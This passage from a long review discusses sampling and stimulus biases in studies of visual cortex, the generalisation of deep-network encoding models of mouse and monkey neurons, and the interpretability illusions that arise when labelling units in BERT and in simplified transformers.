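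Neurons that rarely fire may well be the majority. Spikes use a lot of energy, and estimates of the brain's energy use imply that neurons in primate cortex average about one spike per second. Many published studies report rates well above that even when the animal is shown no particular stimulus, which suggests that their samples contain too many active neurons.

Olshausen illustrates the bias by assuming that firing rates follow an exponential distribution, in which low rates are the most common. If the average rate is μ and the electrode finds only neurons that fire faster than a threshold T, then

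share of neurons found = e^(−T/μ)

average rate of the neurons found = μ + T

If μ is one spike per second, a threshold of only 0.92 spikes per second misses 60 percent of neurons. The detected neurons average 1.92 spikes per second, nearly twice the true average.

In this example, the missed 60 percent of neurons produce only 23 percent of the spikes. Weighting neurons by how much they fire, instead of counting them equally, would therefore raise s to 0.77. With v at 0.35, the share unaccounted for would fall to 73 percent. But a neuron that fires rarely may convey a lot when it does. Olshausen cites the songbird brain, where researchers found that an extremely sparse code underlies the sequences of activity for song.

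Other methods depend less on a neuron's firing rate. Researchers can leave electrodes in place for a long time, or stimulate a neuron's output fibre and detect the spike that travels back to the cell body. With both methods, they find many more neurons that rarely fire. Olshausen and Field had to assume the same was true of V1, but later recordings from cat V1 with many-contact silicon electrodes detected neurons that fired less than once every 20 seconds.

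The choice of stimulus also affects which neurons are sampled. *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* notes that much of the foundational work on vision used stimuli tuned by hand to suit each neuron. A researcher who adjusts a bar until the neuron fires strongly, and moves on if it never does, will end up sampling neurons that respond strongly to bars.

Recording from one neuron at a time also leaves out most of that neuron's input. Fibres from the geniculate nucleus arrive in layer 4 of V1 but supply less than 5 percent of its excitatory input, and most of the rest comes from other neurons in the cortex. Olshausen cites a study in which the ongoing activity of the surrounding population could account for 80 percent of the variance in a single neuron's responses. Much of this variation occurs between showings of the same stimulus, so even a model that captured all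 of the explainable variance would miss it.

### A survey of mouse visual cortex

Fifteen years after Olshausen and Field's estimate, a team led by Saskia de Vries, Jérôme Lecoq and Michael Buice published a survey of nearly 60,000 neurons in six visual areas of 243 awake mice, made without searching for active neurons. The mice carried a gene for a protein that glows when calcium enters an active neuron, and a microscope recorded the glow from many neurons at once. The animals saw simple patterns, photographs and film clips, including the opening shot of *Touch of Evil*. The team grouped the neurons by the kinds of stimulus they responded to reliably.

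Fewer than 10 percent of the neurons followed the textbook model, in which each neuron detects a specific feature, such as an edge, at a particular place in view. The Allen Institute's *Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way Scientists Thought, Study Finds* reports that about two-thirds of the others responded reliably to something, but more narrowly than the model predicts. The other third of this group were active but did not respond reliably to any of the stimuli. Whether the mouse was running explained only a small part of the variability. De Vries does not think the earlier studies were wrong. The cells they described exist but make up a very small fraction of the cortex.

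The survey's 10 percent is the share of neurons that behave as the textbooks describe, whereas Olshausen and Field's 40 percent is the share that experimenters would have found, so it would be wrong to substitute one for the other in their formula. The survey is more useful as evidence about u. In mice, at least, the neurons that a traditional search would miss seem to behave differently from those it would find, so the assumption that u equals v looks too optimistic.

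The result may not apply to cats and monkeys, the animals whose study produced the textbook model. Both see more sharply at the centre of gaze than mice do. Buice responds that the team wanted to learn how cortex computes rather than how mice see, and that the structure of this computation is probably universal. The survey did not test that hypothesis. The 10 percent figure also combines data from six areas, only one of which is V1. Some neurons in the unresponsive third may have responded too weakly for the microscope to detect, because isolated spikes do not always produce a measurable glow.

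Other neurons may not have responded to the gratings, photographs or *Touch of Evil* only because the experiments didn't include anything they respond to. Buice prepared a ten-hour reel of clips from nature documentaries for the next round of experiments.

### Why no experiment can show every image

Ten hours is a tiny sample. Olshausen takes a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, far smaller than any photograph, and allows each pixel 6 bits, or 64 shades of grey. The number of different patches is

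64⁶⁴ = 2³⁸⁴ ≈ 4 × 10¹¹⁵

An experimenter who showed ten patches a second, day and night, would show about 3 × 10⁸ in a year. Even if each of the 64 pixels were only black or white, there would be 2⁶⁴ possible patches, and showing them all would take 58 billion years, about four times the age of the universe. Because V1 neurons also respond to changes over time, the experimenter would need to show every sequence of patches, and the number of two-patch sequences alone is the square of the number of patches.

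The weakest assumption that helps with so small a sample is that the neuron's response changes smoothly with the stimulus. If turning a bar by 10 degrees hardly changes the firing rate, 18 orientations are enough to map the whole tuning curve. But smoothness alone isn't enough when 64 pixels can vary, because testing even two values per pixel would require the 2⁶⁴ patches just mentioned.

A much more powerful assumption is that only a few combinations of pixels matter. An LN model of this patch has 64 weights and a curve, which an experimenter can estimate from an hour of recording, or 36,000 patches. Including the square of each pixel and the product of every two pixels adds 2,080 weights. If the neuron instead combines the outputs of several filters in some unknown way, the experimenter has to measure its response to each combination of outputs. Dividing each filter's output into ten ranges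 gives 100 combinations for two filters and 100,000 for five, which is more than the 36,000 patches shown in an hour.

Natural images are restricted in a similar way. Neighbouring points in them tend to have similar brightness, whereas nearly all of the 2³⁸⁴ patches look like television static. No animal will ever see those patches, so a model meant only to describe natural vision does not have to account for them.

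Models can extrapolate furthest when they describe the mechanism. In the early 1950s, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how a nerve fibre produces a spike. They held the fibre's voltage at fixed levels, which never happens in life, and measured the current. Their equations describe how the membrane's permeability to ions depends on voltage. That dependence is the same whatever caused the voltage to change, so the equations also apply to inputs that Hodgkin and Huxley never tried. Carandini and colleagues doubt that injecting natural-looking currents would have led to such elegant equations, even with modern computers.

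Nobody has equations of this kind for V1. Instead, according to *A Large-scale Standardized Physiological Pipeline Reveals Functional Organization* (de Vries, 2020), researchers assumed that responses to stimuli such as gratings capture the key features of a neuron's behaviour and that any deviations are fairly minor. Predictions based on this assumption were weak, which put it back in question. Olshausen suspects that even the distinction between simple and complex cells could result partly from stimulating neurons with bars. He and Field proposed a different assumption, that the nonlinearities important for vision are most likely to appear when the animal sees the kinds of things it normally sees.

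### Natural scenes or designed stimuli

In 2005, Gidon Felsen and Yang Dan argued that neuroscientists need natural scenes to understand how the visual system works. One reason is that, in the experiment by Felsen and colleagues described earlier, complex cells were more sensitive to their preferred features in natural images than in random ones.

Another reason is that a neuron's response also depends on what surrounds its receptive field. Experimenters usually study this effect by placing bars or gratings around the receptive field, but the number of possible arrangements is enormous, and most never occur in nature. William Vinje and Jack Gallant instead showed V1 neurons a natural movie, first confined to the classical receptive field and then extended to four times its diameter. The wider view suppressed some responses and strengthened others. In one neuron, the average information per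 spike rose from 0.18 to 0.67 bits, and across neurons it nearly doubled. Olshausen thinks this effect is hard to predict from experiments with bars and gratings.

Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, took the opposite side. They list what researchers had added to the early models of V1 cells:

- extra filters, combined in more general ways
- gain controls for brightness, contrast and timing
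- adaptation to contrast
- suppression from outside the receptive field
- more realistic spike generation

Researchers discovered all of these with synthetic stimuli, as Rust and Movshon point out. On their account, Vinje and Gallant's result would reflect a mechanism that experiments with simpler stimuli had already revealed.

Rust and Movshon's main objection is that natural images are uncontrolled. When a neuron fires at a photograph, edges, textures and shading are present together, so the experimenter has to assume a model to tell which of them mattered. That model is usually a variant of the early ones, without gain control or surround suppression. Rust and Movshon therefore find it unsurprising that these models predict responses to natural scenes poorly. The failure shows that the models lack mechanisms already known from other experiments, but it isn't evidence of undiscovered ones.

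If Rust and Movshon are right, Olshausen and Field's v measures the models that researchers happened to test, and a model with all the known mechanisms would do better. They also say that no experiment has shown such a model to fail on natural stimuli. But they acknowledge that nobody could yet fit it to an individual cell, so it had not been tested. Carandini and colleagues, a group that includes Rust, Dan, Olshausen and Gallant, conclude that V1 research remains open to Olshausen's criticisms until someone builds such a model and tests it on complex movies.

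### A model that learned from photographs and failed on stripes

A later study of human vision gives Rust and Movshon's side a concrete example. Martinez-Garcia, Bertalmío and Malo (2019), in *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded*, examined a model that predicts how visible a distortion in a photograph will be. Its last stage resembles V1. Filters tuned to different orientations and spatial frequencies respond to the image, and each response is then divided by a weighted sum of its neighbours' activity:

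xᵢ = eᵢ / (bᵢ + Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ eⱼ)

Here eᵢ is the strength of filter i's output, bᵢ is a constant that keeps the denominator from getting close to zero when activity is low, and Hᵢⱼ sets how strongly filter j suppresses filter i. The full model also keeps the sign of each output. In the first version, a filter could suppress only filters with the same orientation and spatial frequency.

The researchers had tuned this version to a large database of people's ratings of photographs with noise, compression and other distortions. It predicted the ratings better than a widely used measure of image quality. They then tested it on masking, in which a background makes a pattern on top of it harder to see. People find fine stripes harder to see against other fine stripes than against broad ones, and V1 neurons show a similar effect. In the model, both backgrounds reduced the response to fine stripes by the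 same amount.

Masking affects the ratings in the database because noise is less visible in a busy part of a photograph. But the database has no images that isolate the effect of one spatial frequency on another, so a model could predict the ratings well while getting that effect wrong. Martinez-Garcia and colleagues then built a second version that allowed suppression between different frequencies and orientations. With settings carried over from the first version, it matched the ratings but failed the masking test in the same way as the first. After they adjusted it by hand, using the stripes as a guide, it passed the masking test and still predicted the ratings well.

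The first version was misspecified because it had no term for suppression between frequencies. The second version had the term, but the ratings did not determine its value. Tens of thousands more ratings of similar photographs might not have helped, but a few striped patterns revealed the fault at once and suggested how to correct it.

The study doesn't show that natural images are generally worse for fitting. The researchers checked the model against the broad trend of masking, not against measured thresholds, and a database with more suitable photographs might have constrained the model. In the retina, networks fitted to natural scenes reproduced responses to flashes that networks fitted to noise did not. In both cases, the result depends on whether the fitting stimuli engage the mechanism that the test relies on. Natural scenes engage many mechanisms, often in combinations that are hard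 to separate, while designed stimuli can isolate a mechanism that experimenters have already thought of. Experimenters can also choose stimuli for which rival models predict different responses.

### What each side concedes

The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Rust and Movshon accept that responses to natural scenes will always be the standard for judging a model, and that natural stimuli may be the best or even the only way to begin in higher visual areas, where little is known about the circuits. In V4, one such area, a Fourier power model explained only about 10 percent of the explainable variance. Rust and Movshon also think researchers should consider the statistics of natural images when designing synthetic stimuli. Felsen and colleagues did this, and their results with artificial stimuli provided one of the better arguments for using natural scenes.

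Gallant calls simple stimuli a powerful way to test specific hypotheses, and Olshausen grants that much of the available data supports the standard model of V1. Dan acknowledges that the precautions needed when correcting for correlations in natural images affect the estimate of a neuron's preferred spatial frequency. Sharpee and colleagues found this problem in simple cells. Dan considers it an open question how well maps of complex cells made with this correction predict the cells' preferred spatial frequency.

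## Deep-network models of mouse and monkey visual cortex on new kinds of stimuli

Rust and Movshon acknowledged that nobody could fit a V1 model with all the known mechanisms to an individual cell. With a deep network, researchers can fit the recordings without specifying the mechanisms. If gain control or surround suppression affects the responses enough, the fitted network should reproduce it. Such networks generalised better than LN models in the retina, and in monkey V1, networks fitted to responses to photographs also predicted responses to textures made from those photographs. Recordings and networks have since become much larger, which raises the question of whether size alone can make a model accurate for kinds of stimuli it wasn't fitted to.

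### One network for many mice

In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded from about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 awake mice. Like the Allen Institute team, they used a microscope to detect calcium entering active neurons. They first fitted a single network to more than 900 minutes of responses to natural videos, recorded from about 66,000 neurons in eight of the mice.

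The network has four parts. One uses pupil position to estimate where each part of the video fell on the retina. Another takes in running speed and pupil size, to allow for the effects of running and alertness. The largest part, the core, turns the video and these signals into features that all the neurons share. The last part, the readout, gives each neuron a position in the visual field and a weight for every feature, then predicts the neuron's activity from the weighted sum of the features at that position. The readout therefore resembles an LN model whose inputs are learned features instead of pixels.

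An hour of recording from one mouse is too little to fit a network of this size well. But visual neurons respond in similar ways in different mice, so a core fitted to many animals should also suit a new one. To adapt the network to a new mouse, Wang and colleagues kept the core fixed and refitted the other three parts using between 4 and 76 minutes of that mouse's responses to natural videos. For comparison, they fitted all parts of a separate network, including the core, using only the same data.

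They tested both networks in four new mice, with about 8,000 to 10,000 neurons in each. The test stimuli included new natural videos and five kinds of stimulus that were absent from all the fitting data:

- still photographs
- drifting Gabors, which are small, soft-edged patches of moving stripes
- flashing dots with blurred edges
- directional pink noise, a random pattern that moves coherently in one direction
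- fields of random dots, of which half or all move together

The score was a correlation corrected for noise:

CC_norm = CC / CC_max

CC is the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses after averaging over repeats, and CC_max is the highest correlation a perfect model could reach. In the earlier example, the stimulus-driven variance was 4 and the variance after averaging 20 responses was 4.3, so CC_max is √(4/4.3), or 0.96. The square of CC_norm is the share of explainable variance that a suitably rescaled prediction would capture.

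### Accuracy on natural videos and artificial stimuli

On new natural videos, the networks with the shared core reached a median score of 0.65 in every mouse with less than 30 minutes of that mouse's data, while the single-mouse networks needed more than 60 minutes. On drifting Gabors, the networks with the shared core passed 0.55 after fitting to 16 minutes of natural video, and the single-mouse networks again needed more than an hour. The shared core also improved predictions for the photographs, dots, noise and coherent motion. These results come from the article as *Nature* published it in April 2025, and the journal issued a correction in April 2026.

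Scores of 0.65 and 0.55 correspond to about 42 and 30 percent of the explainable variance. The networks reached these scores with different amounts of data, so the difference is only a rough guide to how much accuracy they lose on Gabors. Still, they clearly kept much of their accuracy on a kind of stimulus absent from their training data. Going from natural scenes to Gabors, rather than the reverse, may have helped, since models fitted to natural scenes also generalised best in the salamander retina and the cat's area 18.

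Wang and colleagues attribute most of their improvement over earlier models to the amount of data. In networks fitted to single mice, removing the part that handles running and pupil size lowered the score by only 2.8 percent, and removing the part that handles eye position lowered it by 2.3 percent. Running may still matter to a neuron despite the small drop, because the score is computed after averaging over repeats of a video. A mouse may run during one repeat and rest during the next, so averaging removes much of the effect of running.

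Because the score is a correlation, it is also unaffected by errors of scale. The results show that the network can predict when a neuron's response to each kind of stimulus rises and falls, but not whether it can predict how much more strongly the neuron responds to one kind than to another.

In a second test, Wang and colleagues used the network in place of the mouse to measure tuning. They showed directional noise to three new mice and to the networks fitted to those mice's responses to natural videos, then compared about 30,000 neurons with their simulated counterparts. They measured the strength of orientation tuning with an index:

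OSI = |Σ r̄(θ) e^(2iθ)| / Σ r̄(θ)

Here r̄(θ) is the average response to motion in direction θ. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to all orientations and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. The median difference between the real and simulated preferred orientation was 4 degrees among the 11 percent of neurons with a simulated index above 0.5, and 7 degrees among the 43 percent with a simulated index above 0.3. Random guesses would give a median of 45 degrees.

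The index itself also agreed closely between real and simulated neurons. But neither measure depends on the scale of the responses, so both can match even if the network mispredicts how strongly the neurons respond, as Smyth and colleagues' maps did in ferrets.

Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers can measure this kind of tuning in a validated network and save their time with the animal for other experiments. This is reasonable for orientation, which they checked directly in thousands of neurons. For a property that nobody has checked, a simulated tuning curve is an extrapolation, and the good match for orientation is only indirect evidence that the curve is correct.

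### More data and larger networks

In *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) used a much larger set of recordings, from more than 2.3 million neurons in 73 mice. They fitted networks of several sizes to different amounts of the data. Accuracy kept improving as they added data, but enlarging the networks beyond a moderate size helped little. If the networks had been too simple to describe visual cortex, enlarging them should have helped more, so for now the main limit seems to be the data.

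Other studies of scale have had conflicting results. Willeke and colleagues cite work by Gokce and Schrimpf in which larger vision networks matched behaviour better, but their match to neural activity plateaued. Antonello and colleagues found no plateau when they predicted brain-imaging responses to language. The limit may depend on the brain area and the type of recording.

A larger dataset can contain more neurons, more animals or more kinds of stimulus, and these do not all help equally with generalization. For example, if two inputs are equal on every trial, recording from more neurons would not reveal which one drives a given neuron.

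The *OmniMouse* recordings included responses to natural images and videos, and also to Gabors, directional noise, flashing dots and random-dot motion, the same kinds of artificial stimulus that Wang and colleagues had kept out of their fitting data. Adding these to the fitting data is a sensible way to build a more useful model, but a good score on new examples of them is then a held-out result. An out-of-domain test has to use kinds of stimulus that the model was not fitted to.

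The network can also take the activity of other neurons as an input. Willeke and colleagues fitted it with 119 combinations of inputs, hiding some of the video, behaviour or neural activity each time, so that it could make predictions from whatever was available. This could help with context dependence, because the activity of neighbouring neurons can reflect alertness or recent stimuli, which the current image does not show. However, it requires a recording from the same animal at the same time, so it cannot improve predictions made from the stimulus alone.

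### Inside the mouse network

A network can predict responses well without processing images as the brain does. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) showed drifting gratings and moving patterns of lines and dots to the network of Wang and colleagues. They recorded the activity of 2,000 units at each stage and compared it with existing recordings from the retina and V1 of mice that had seen such stimuli.

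The core begins with convolutional layers, called the encoder, which mostly represent what is in the current few frames. The activity of the recurrent stage that follows also depends on its own earlier activity. Bertram and colleagues compared each stage with the brain using four measures. One of them, representational similarity analysis, calculates how different the population's responses are for every pair of stimuli, separately for the network and the brain, then checks whether the pairs rank in the same order in both. The table gives the average of the four measures, and higher values mean a closer match.

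| Stage of the network | Match with retina | Match with V1 |
|---|---|---|
| First encoder layer | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Late encoder layer | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Recurrent stage | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Readout features | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Output (simulated neurons) | 0.34 | 0.48 |

The early layers did not resemble the retina, although the retina is the first stage of the mouse's visual system. The recurrent stage matched V1 best, slightly better than the output, which is the only stage that the fitting procedure compares with real neurons.

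Bertram and colleagues also examined how the activity of a population of neurons changes over time. At each moment, the activity is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and over a trial the point traces a path. In the retina and V1, paths for the same stimulus form a tight bundle, and different stimuli produce different bundles. In the model's late encoder layer, the paths were much the same for every stimulus. Bundles appeared from the recurrent stage onward and were about as tight as in V1, but their paths crossed less often. The crossing score for V1 was about 150 times that of the recurrent stage and 11 times that of the output.

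The researchers interpret the crossings as a sign that real V1 activity is more complex. Noise in the recordings could also make paths cross, but they doubt that it fully explains the crossings. Noise should make the paths erratic from the start, and most of the crossings came towards the end of each trial.

The simulated neurons also differed from real ones. Many gave only a brief burst of activity, which was far less common in the V1 recordings. Bertram and colleagues conclude that the network is only a "partial digital twin" of the mouse. This mismatch matters more than the differences in the early layers because the network is meant to simulate the neurons accurately.

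Some of the differences may come from how the comparison was made. The recordings came from other mice, which viewed the screen from 25 centimetres instead of 15. Bertram and colleagues compensated by scaling the stimuli by 0.7, which they chose because it made the stimuli easiest to distinguish in the network. The original microscope also measured each neuron only six or seven times a second, too slowly to capture the fine timing of its responses, though fast enough to distinguish a brief burst from activity that lasts a second. A large group of encoder units responded strongly to everything because of the way convolutional networks fill in the space beyond the edge of an image. This group disappeared when the researchers sampled only units near the centre.

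Whether the internal differences matter depends on how researchers use the network. The fitting procedure doesn't require the encoder to resemble a retina, and a researcher who only wants predictions doesn't need it to. But a researcher who switches off part of the network to learn what the corresponding part of the brain does needs both parts to work alike. One network reproduced the retina's omitted-stimulus response, but the mechanism it suggested left out an essential inhibitory cell.

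There is also evidence that the fitted network's feature weights reflect real anatomical differences between neurons. Wang and colleagues applied the network to MICrONS, a project that recorded the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in one mouse and then mapped the same tissue with an electron microscope. Although the fitting used no anatomical data, a simple classifier could use the feature weights alone to identify which of four visual areas a neuron was in 68 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. It could identify which of 11 cell types a neuron belonged to 32 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent by chance. These results do not show that the network computes its features as the cortex does.

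A comparison of eight networks shows more directly that prediction scores do not determine a network's internal features. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) fitted the networks to V1 recordings from three mice running freely in an arena. The networks differed only in their first stage, the visual encoder. Lima and colleagues then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on the encoder's output to identify which of eight orientations a grating had.

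| Encoder | Correlation with held-out V1 responses | Accuracy in identifying orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network from an earlier V1 model | 0.527 | 78% |
| SqueezeNet | 0.533 | 61% |
| Chance | – | 12.5% |

The network with the slightly better prediction score was considerably worse at representing orientation, which V1 researchers have studied for decades. The two networks detected a faint target about equally well. Across all eight networks, better prediction of neural responses correlated with better performance on both tasks (0.79 for orientation and 0.88 for target detection). A prediction score is therefore informative about a network's features, but two networks with the same score can still have different features.

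The classifier measures what a researcher could extract from the encoder, not what the network predicts for real neurons. Two networks could represent orientation differently and still predict similar responses to gratings, if their later stages compensate for the difference. A researcher would have to compare the predicted responses to find out whether they differ.

### Photographs withheld from a model of monkey inferotemporal cortex

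The mouse results involve obvious changes in stimulus, from natural videos to stripes or dots. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found large losses in accuracy with a much subtler change, from some photographs to others. They recorded from seven macaques viewing 8,233 natural images, each shown for 83 milliseconds at a time. Most of the electrodes were in inferotemporal cortex, the region where Chang and colleagues studied coloured objects, and the rest in V2 and V4.

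Their encoding models used a network already trained on large collections of images to convert each photograph into a list of features. Ridge regression then found a weight for each feature to predict each neuron's response. The researchers fitted only these weights to the monkey data. They tried eight networks, including ResNet-18, a standard network for recognising objects, and CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text.

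They divided the same photographs into fitting and test sets in several ways. For the ordinary held-out test, they set aside a random quarter. For the out-of-domain tests, they ranked the photographs by hue, saturation, contrast, intensity or colour temperature, and withheld the top quarter, the bottom quarter or a band in the middle. For example, a model might have to predict responses to the most saturated photographs after being fitted only to responses to the others.

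The score was a squared correlation, again corrected for noise. Madan and colleagues report the out-of-domain score as a fraction of the score on the random quarter, so 1 would mean no loss.

| Network supplying the features | Photographs withheld | Fraction of held-out score retained |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Highest colour temperature | 0.66 (best case) |
| ResNet-18 | Highest hue values | 0.33 |
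| ViT | Highest saturation | 0.20 (worst case) |

These results are for the top-quarter tests, but every network also lost accuracy when the researchers withheld the bottom quarter. Using features from an earlier layer of each network did not solve the problem.

Part of the loss could come from how the score is calculated. Photographs with similar saturation may produce a narrower range of responses than a random selection, and a narrower range lowers a squared correlation even if the errors are no larger. For example, if the stimulus-driven responses to a random quarter of the photographs have a variance of 10 and the model's errors have a variance of 5, the model explains half of the variance. If the responses to the most saturated quarter have a variance of only 6, the same errors leave one sixth explained, and the model appears to retain a third of its accuracy. Correcting for noise doesn't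 remove this effect.

Another of their tests suggests that distance from the fitting data also matters. The researchers picked a photograph at random and ranked the others by how much their ResNet-18 features differed from its own. They fitted the model to photographs from the nearest 80 percent, skipped the next 10 percent, and tested it separately on the nearer and farther halves of the last 10 percent. Accuracy was lower on the nearer half than on held-out photographs from the fitting range, and lower still on the farther half. The two halves were the same size, so the further drop was not due to testing on fewer images.

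To predict the loss for any division of the photographs, Madan and colleagues found the most similar fitting image for every test image and averaged the distances:

D = (1/n) Σⱼ minₖ [1 − cos(uⱼ, vₖ)]

Here n is the number of test images, uⱼ is the list of features for test image j, and vₖ is the list for fitting image k. The cosine is 1 when two lists have the same proportions, so D is small when every test image has a close match in the fitting set. Across the tests based on hue, saturation and the other properties, D had a rank correlation of −0.45 with accuracy. It predicted accuracy better than two more elaborate measures that compared the whole fitting set with the whole test set.

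D is useful as a warning because a researcher can calculate it before recording any responses to the new images. But a correlation of −0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained, and some of that variation probably comes from differences between recording sessions. D also depends on the network used to measure similarity. If that network ignores a property that affects the neurons' responses, two images can appear similar even though the neurons respond to them very differently.

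Cadena and colleagues' networks lost little accuracy between photographs and textures, probably because the two sets of images had so much in common. Madan and colleagues left part of the range of hue, saturation or another property out of the fitting data. Stimuli that look very different to a person can therefore be an easier test for a model than ordinary photographs whose properties fall outside the range it was fitted to.

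Madan and colleagues point out that the vision networks were probably trained on many images like the withheld ones. If so, the features were not new to the networks, and the failure more likely comes from the weights that link the features to the neurons. Features that vary together in the fitting photographs may vary independently in the withheld ones, and the model would then have put weight on the wrong features. Madan and colleagues did not refit the networks themselves to neural data, which Wang and colleagues did in mice, but they suggest that doing so might help.

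Computer vision researchers have dealt with this kind of failure partly by collecting billions of images, but showing that many to a monkey is hardly possible. At the fastest rate in these experiments, one image every 166 milliseconds, a billion images would take more than five years without a break.

### Controversial stimuli

If an experimenter can show only a few images, it makes sense to choose the most informative ones. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, proposed searching for images on which rival models disagree. They developed the method to compare models of human object recognition, but it can also be used to compare models of neurons.

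Suppose that two networks both recognise handwritten digits almost perfectly. Ordinary digits cannot reveal which one is more like a person, because both networks and the person nearly always give the same answer. The researcher chooses two digits, say 3 and 7, and looks for an image that network A classifies as a 3 and network B as a 7. The following score measures how close an image x comes to this goal:

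c(x) = min[p_A(3), 1 − p_A(7), p_B(7), 1 − p_B(3)]

Here p_A(3) is the probability network A assigns to a 3 being present, and the other terms are defined similarly. Because the score is the smallest of the four terms, it is high only if A is confident of a 3 and rejects a 7 while B does the opposite. The search starts from random noise. A computer works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the score, changes all the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats until both networks are confident and disagree.

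People then see the image and rate how likely it is to contain each digit. If they see a 3, network A predicted their judgement better. If they see both digits or neither, that counts against both networks. The researcher repeats this for other digits and other pairs of networks, then scores every network on the full set of images.

Golan and colleagues did this with handwritten digits and with small photographs of objects. In both cases, the models that best predicted people's judgements included a description of what images of each class look like. Models that had learned only to assign labels did worse. None fully explained the judgements.

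The same approach could distinguish between two encoding models of a neuron. In the earlier example, two inputs each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.99. One model predicts r̂ = x₁ and the other predicts r̂ = x₂. On ordinary stimuli, the average squared difference between their predictions is 2 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.02. A designed stimulus with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 is no stronger overall, but the squared difference is 4, which is 200 times as large. The experimenter therefore needs about 1/200 as many presentations to tell which model is right.

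The method is therefore well suited to reducing underdetermination, because it produces the observations that the original stimulus set lacked. For example, researchers could compare the networks of Lima and colleagues by searching for videos to which the networks predict different responses and showing these to a mouse. The method cannot distinguish between models that make the same predictions for every stimulus, even if they work differently inside. Choosing between such models requires other evidence, such as anatomy or the effect of silencing a type of cell.

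The model that does better in the comparison can still be wrong. If the neuron's true response is 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂, the designed stimulus produces a response of 0.2. The first model predicts 1 and the second predicts −1, so the first is closer, with an error of 0.8 against 1.2, but both are badly wrong. A researcher should also report how far the better model falls short of the best possible score, as Golan and colleagues did.

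The search also exploits peculiarities of the two models, so it may find images unlike anything an animal would normally see. A model that predicts responses to these images less accurately could still be the better one for natural scenes. The method doesn't deal with context dependence either, unless the experimenter also varies the animal's state or the preceding stimuli.

Errors that the models share are the hardest to find, because a search for disagreement selects stimuli on which the models' predictions differ. For example, two of the salamander retina networks fitted to jittering photographs could agree about an object moving against its background and both be wrong. Maheswaranathan and colleagues could identify that fault because earlier experiments had shown how retinal cells respond to such objects.

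## Explanations of components inside AI models, tested on other data

Anyone with a copy of an artificial neural network can record the activity of every unit in it. To find out what a unit does, researchers often run a large collection of text through the network, sort the passages by how strongly they activate the unit, and read the ones at the top. If those passages share a subject or a style, researchers use it as the unit's label. The method also works for a direction, whose activation is a weighted sum of the activations of units.

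Explaining the components of an AI model repeats the receptive field experiment with much better access. An electrode misses neurons that rarely fire, but a researcher can list every unit in a network. The same passage always produces the same activation, so there is no trial-to-trial noise. Context dependence is also less of a problem, because a unit's activation depends only on the input and the weights, which stay fixed while the network runs. But the stimulus set is still a sample, because even the largest text collection contains only a tiny share of possible passages.

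### One neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested such labels on BERT, an early language model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers, each the activation of one neuron in the final layer. They ran sentences from four collections through BERT and read the ten from each collection that activated a given neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from one collection had little in common with those from the others.

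| Collection | Sentences | Top sentences for neuron 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages used for question answering | 58,645 | Historical events, with the date first |
| Online novels | 198,085 | A character taking out an object, such as a business card |

A researcher with only the Quora questions might have called neuron 221 a song neuron, much as experimenters with only plain colours would have misjudged the preferred hue of many V4 neurons. Neuron 221 was typical of the neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined, which had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across the four collections.

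Two people judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top ten or a random selection. Both found a pattern for 80 percent of neurons but only 14 percent of random selections, so most of the patterns were real. But they also found one for 82 percent of random directions, which combine all the neurons with arbitrary weights. A clear pattern in a neuron's top ten is therefore weak evidence that the neuron's function is to detect that pattern.

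Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences get similar activations and form clusters, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from the same cluster. Each collection occupies its own region, and the cluster furthest along a direction differs between collections. The top Quora sentences underdetermine the explanation, since "songs", "questions with a quoted title" and "songs or dates" all fit them equally well.

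Some neurons tracked the same words in all four collections, but most trends found in one collection failed in at least one other. The researchers divided each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted common words in each group. Within a single collection, the counts rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.9 percent of pairs showed a steady trend in all four collections, which would almost never happen by chance.

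### Simplified networks that match until the data change

Another way to explain a network is to replace it with a simpler one that is easier to study. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on strings of brackets such as ([]{}), with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to 10 deep. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The trained networks predicted closing brackets perfectly on new strings with familiar arrangements of brackets, almost perfectly on new arrangements, and correctly about 75 percent of the time on strings with deeper nesting.

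A transformer selects which earlier symbols to use by comparing a list of numbers for the current position with a list for each earlier position. The researchers compressed these lists to the few directions in which they varied most, calculated from 1,000 training strings. With only four directions, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original almost 100 percent of the time on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, it often disagreed with the original, which was nearly always right. With eight directions, it still failed on some strings nested 11 or 12 deep that the original handled correctly. Anyone who studied only the simplified network would have expected the original to generalise worse than it did.

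A different simplification had the opposite fault. The original network spreads its attention over several earlier symbols, and the researchers replaced this with a rule that uses only the highest-scoring one. The simplified version matched the original on familiar arrangements and on an out-of-domain test with new arrangements. On a second out-of-domain test, with deeper nesting, the two differed, and the simplified version was slightly more accurate.

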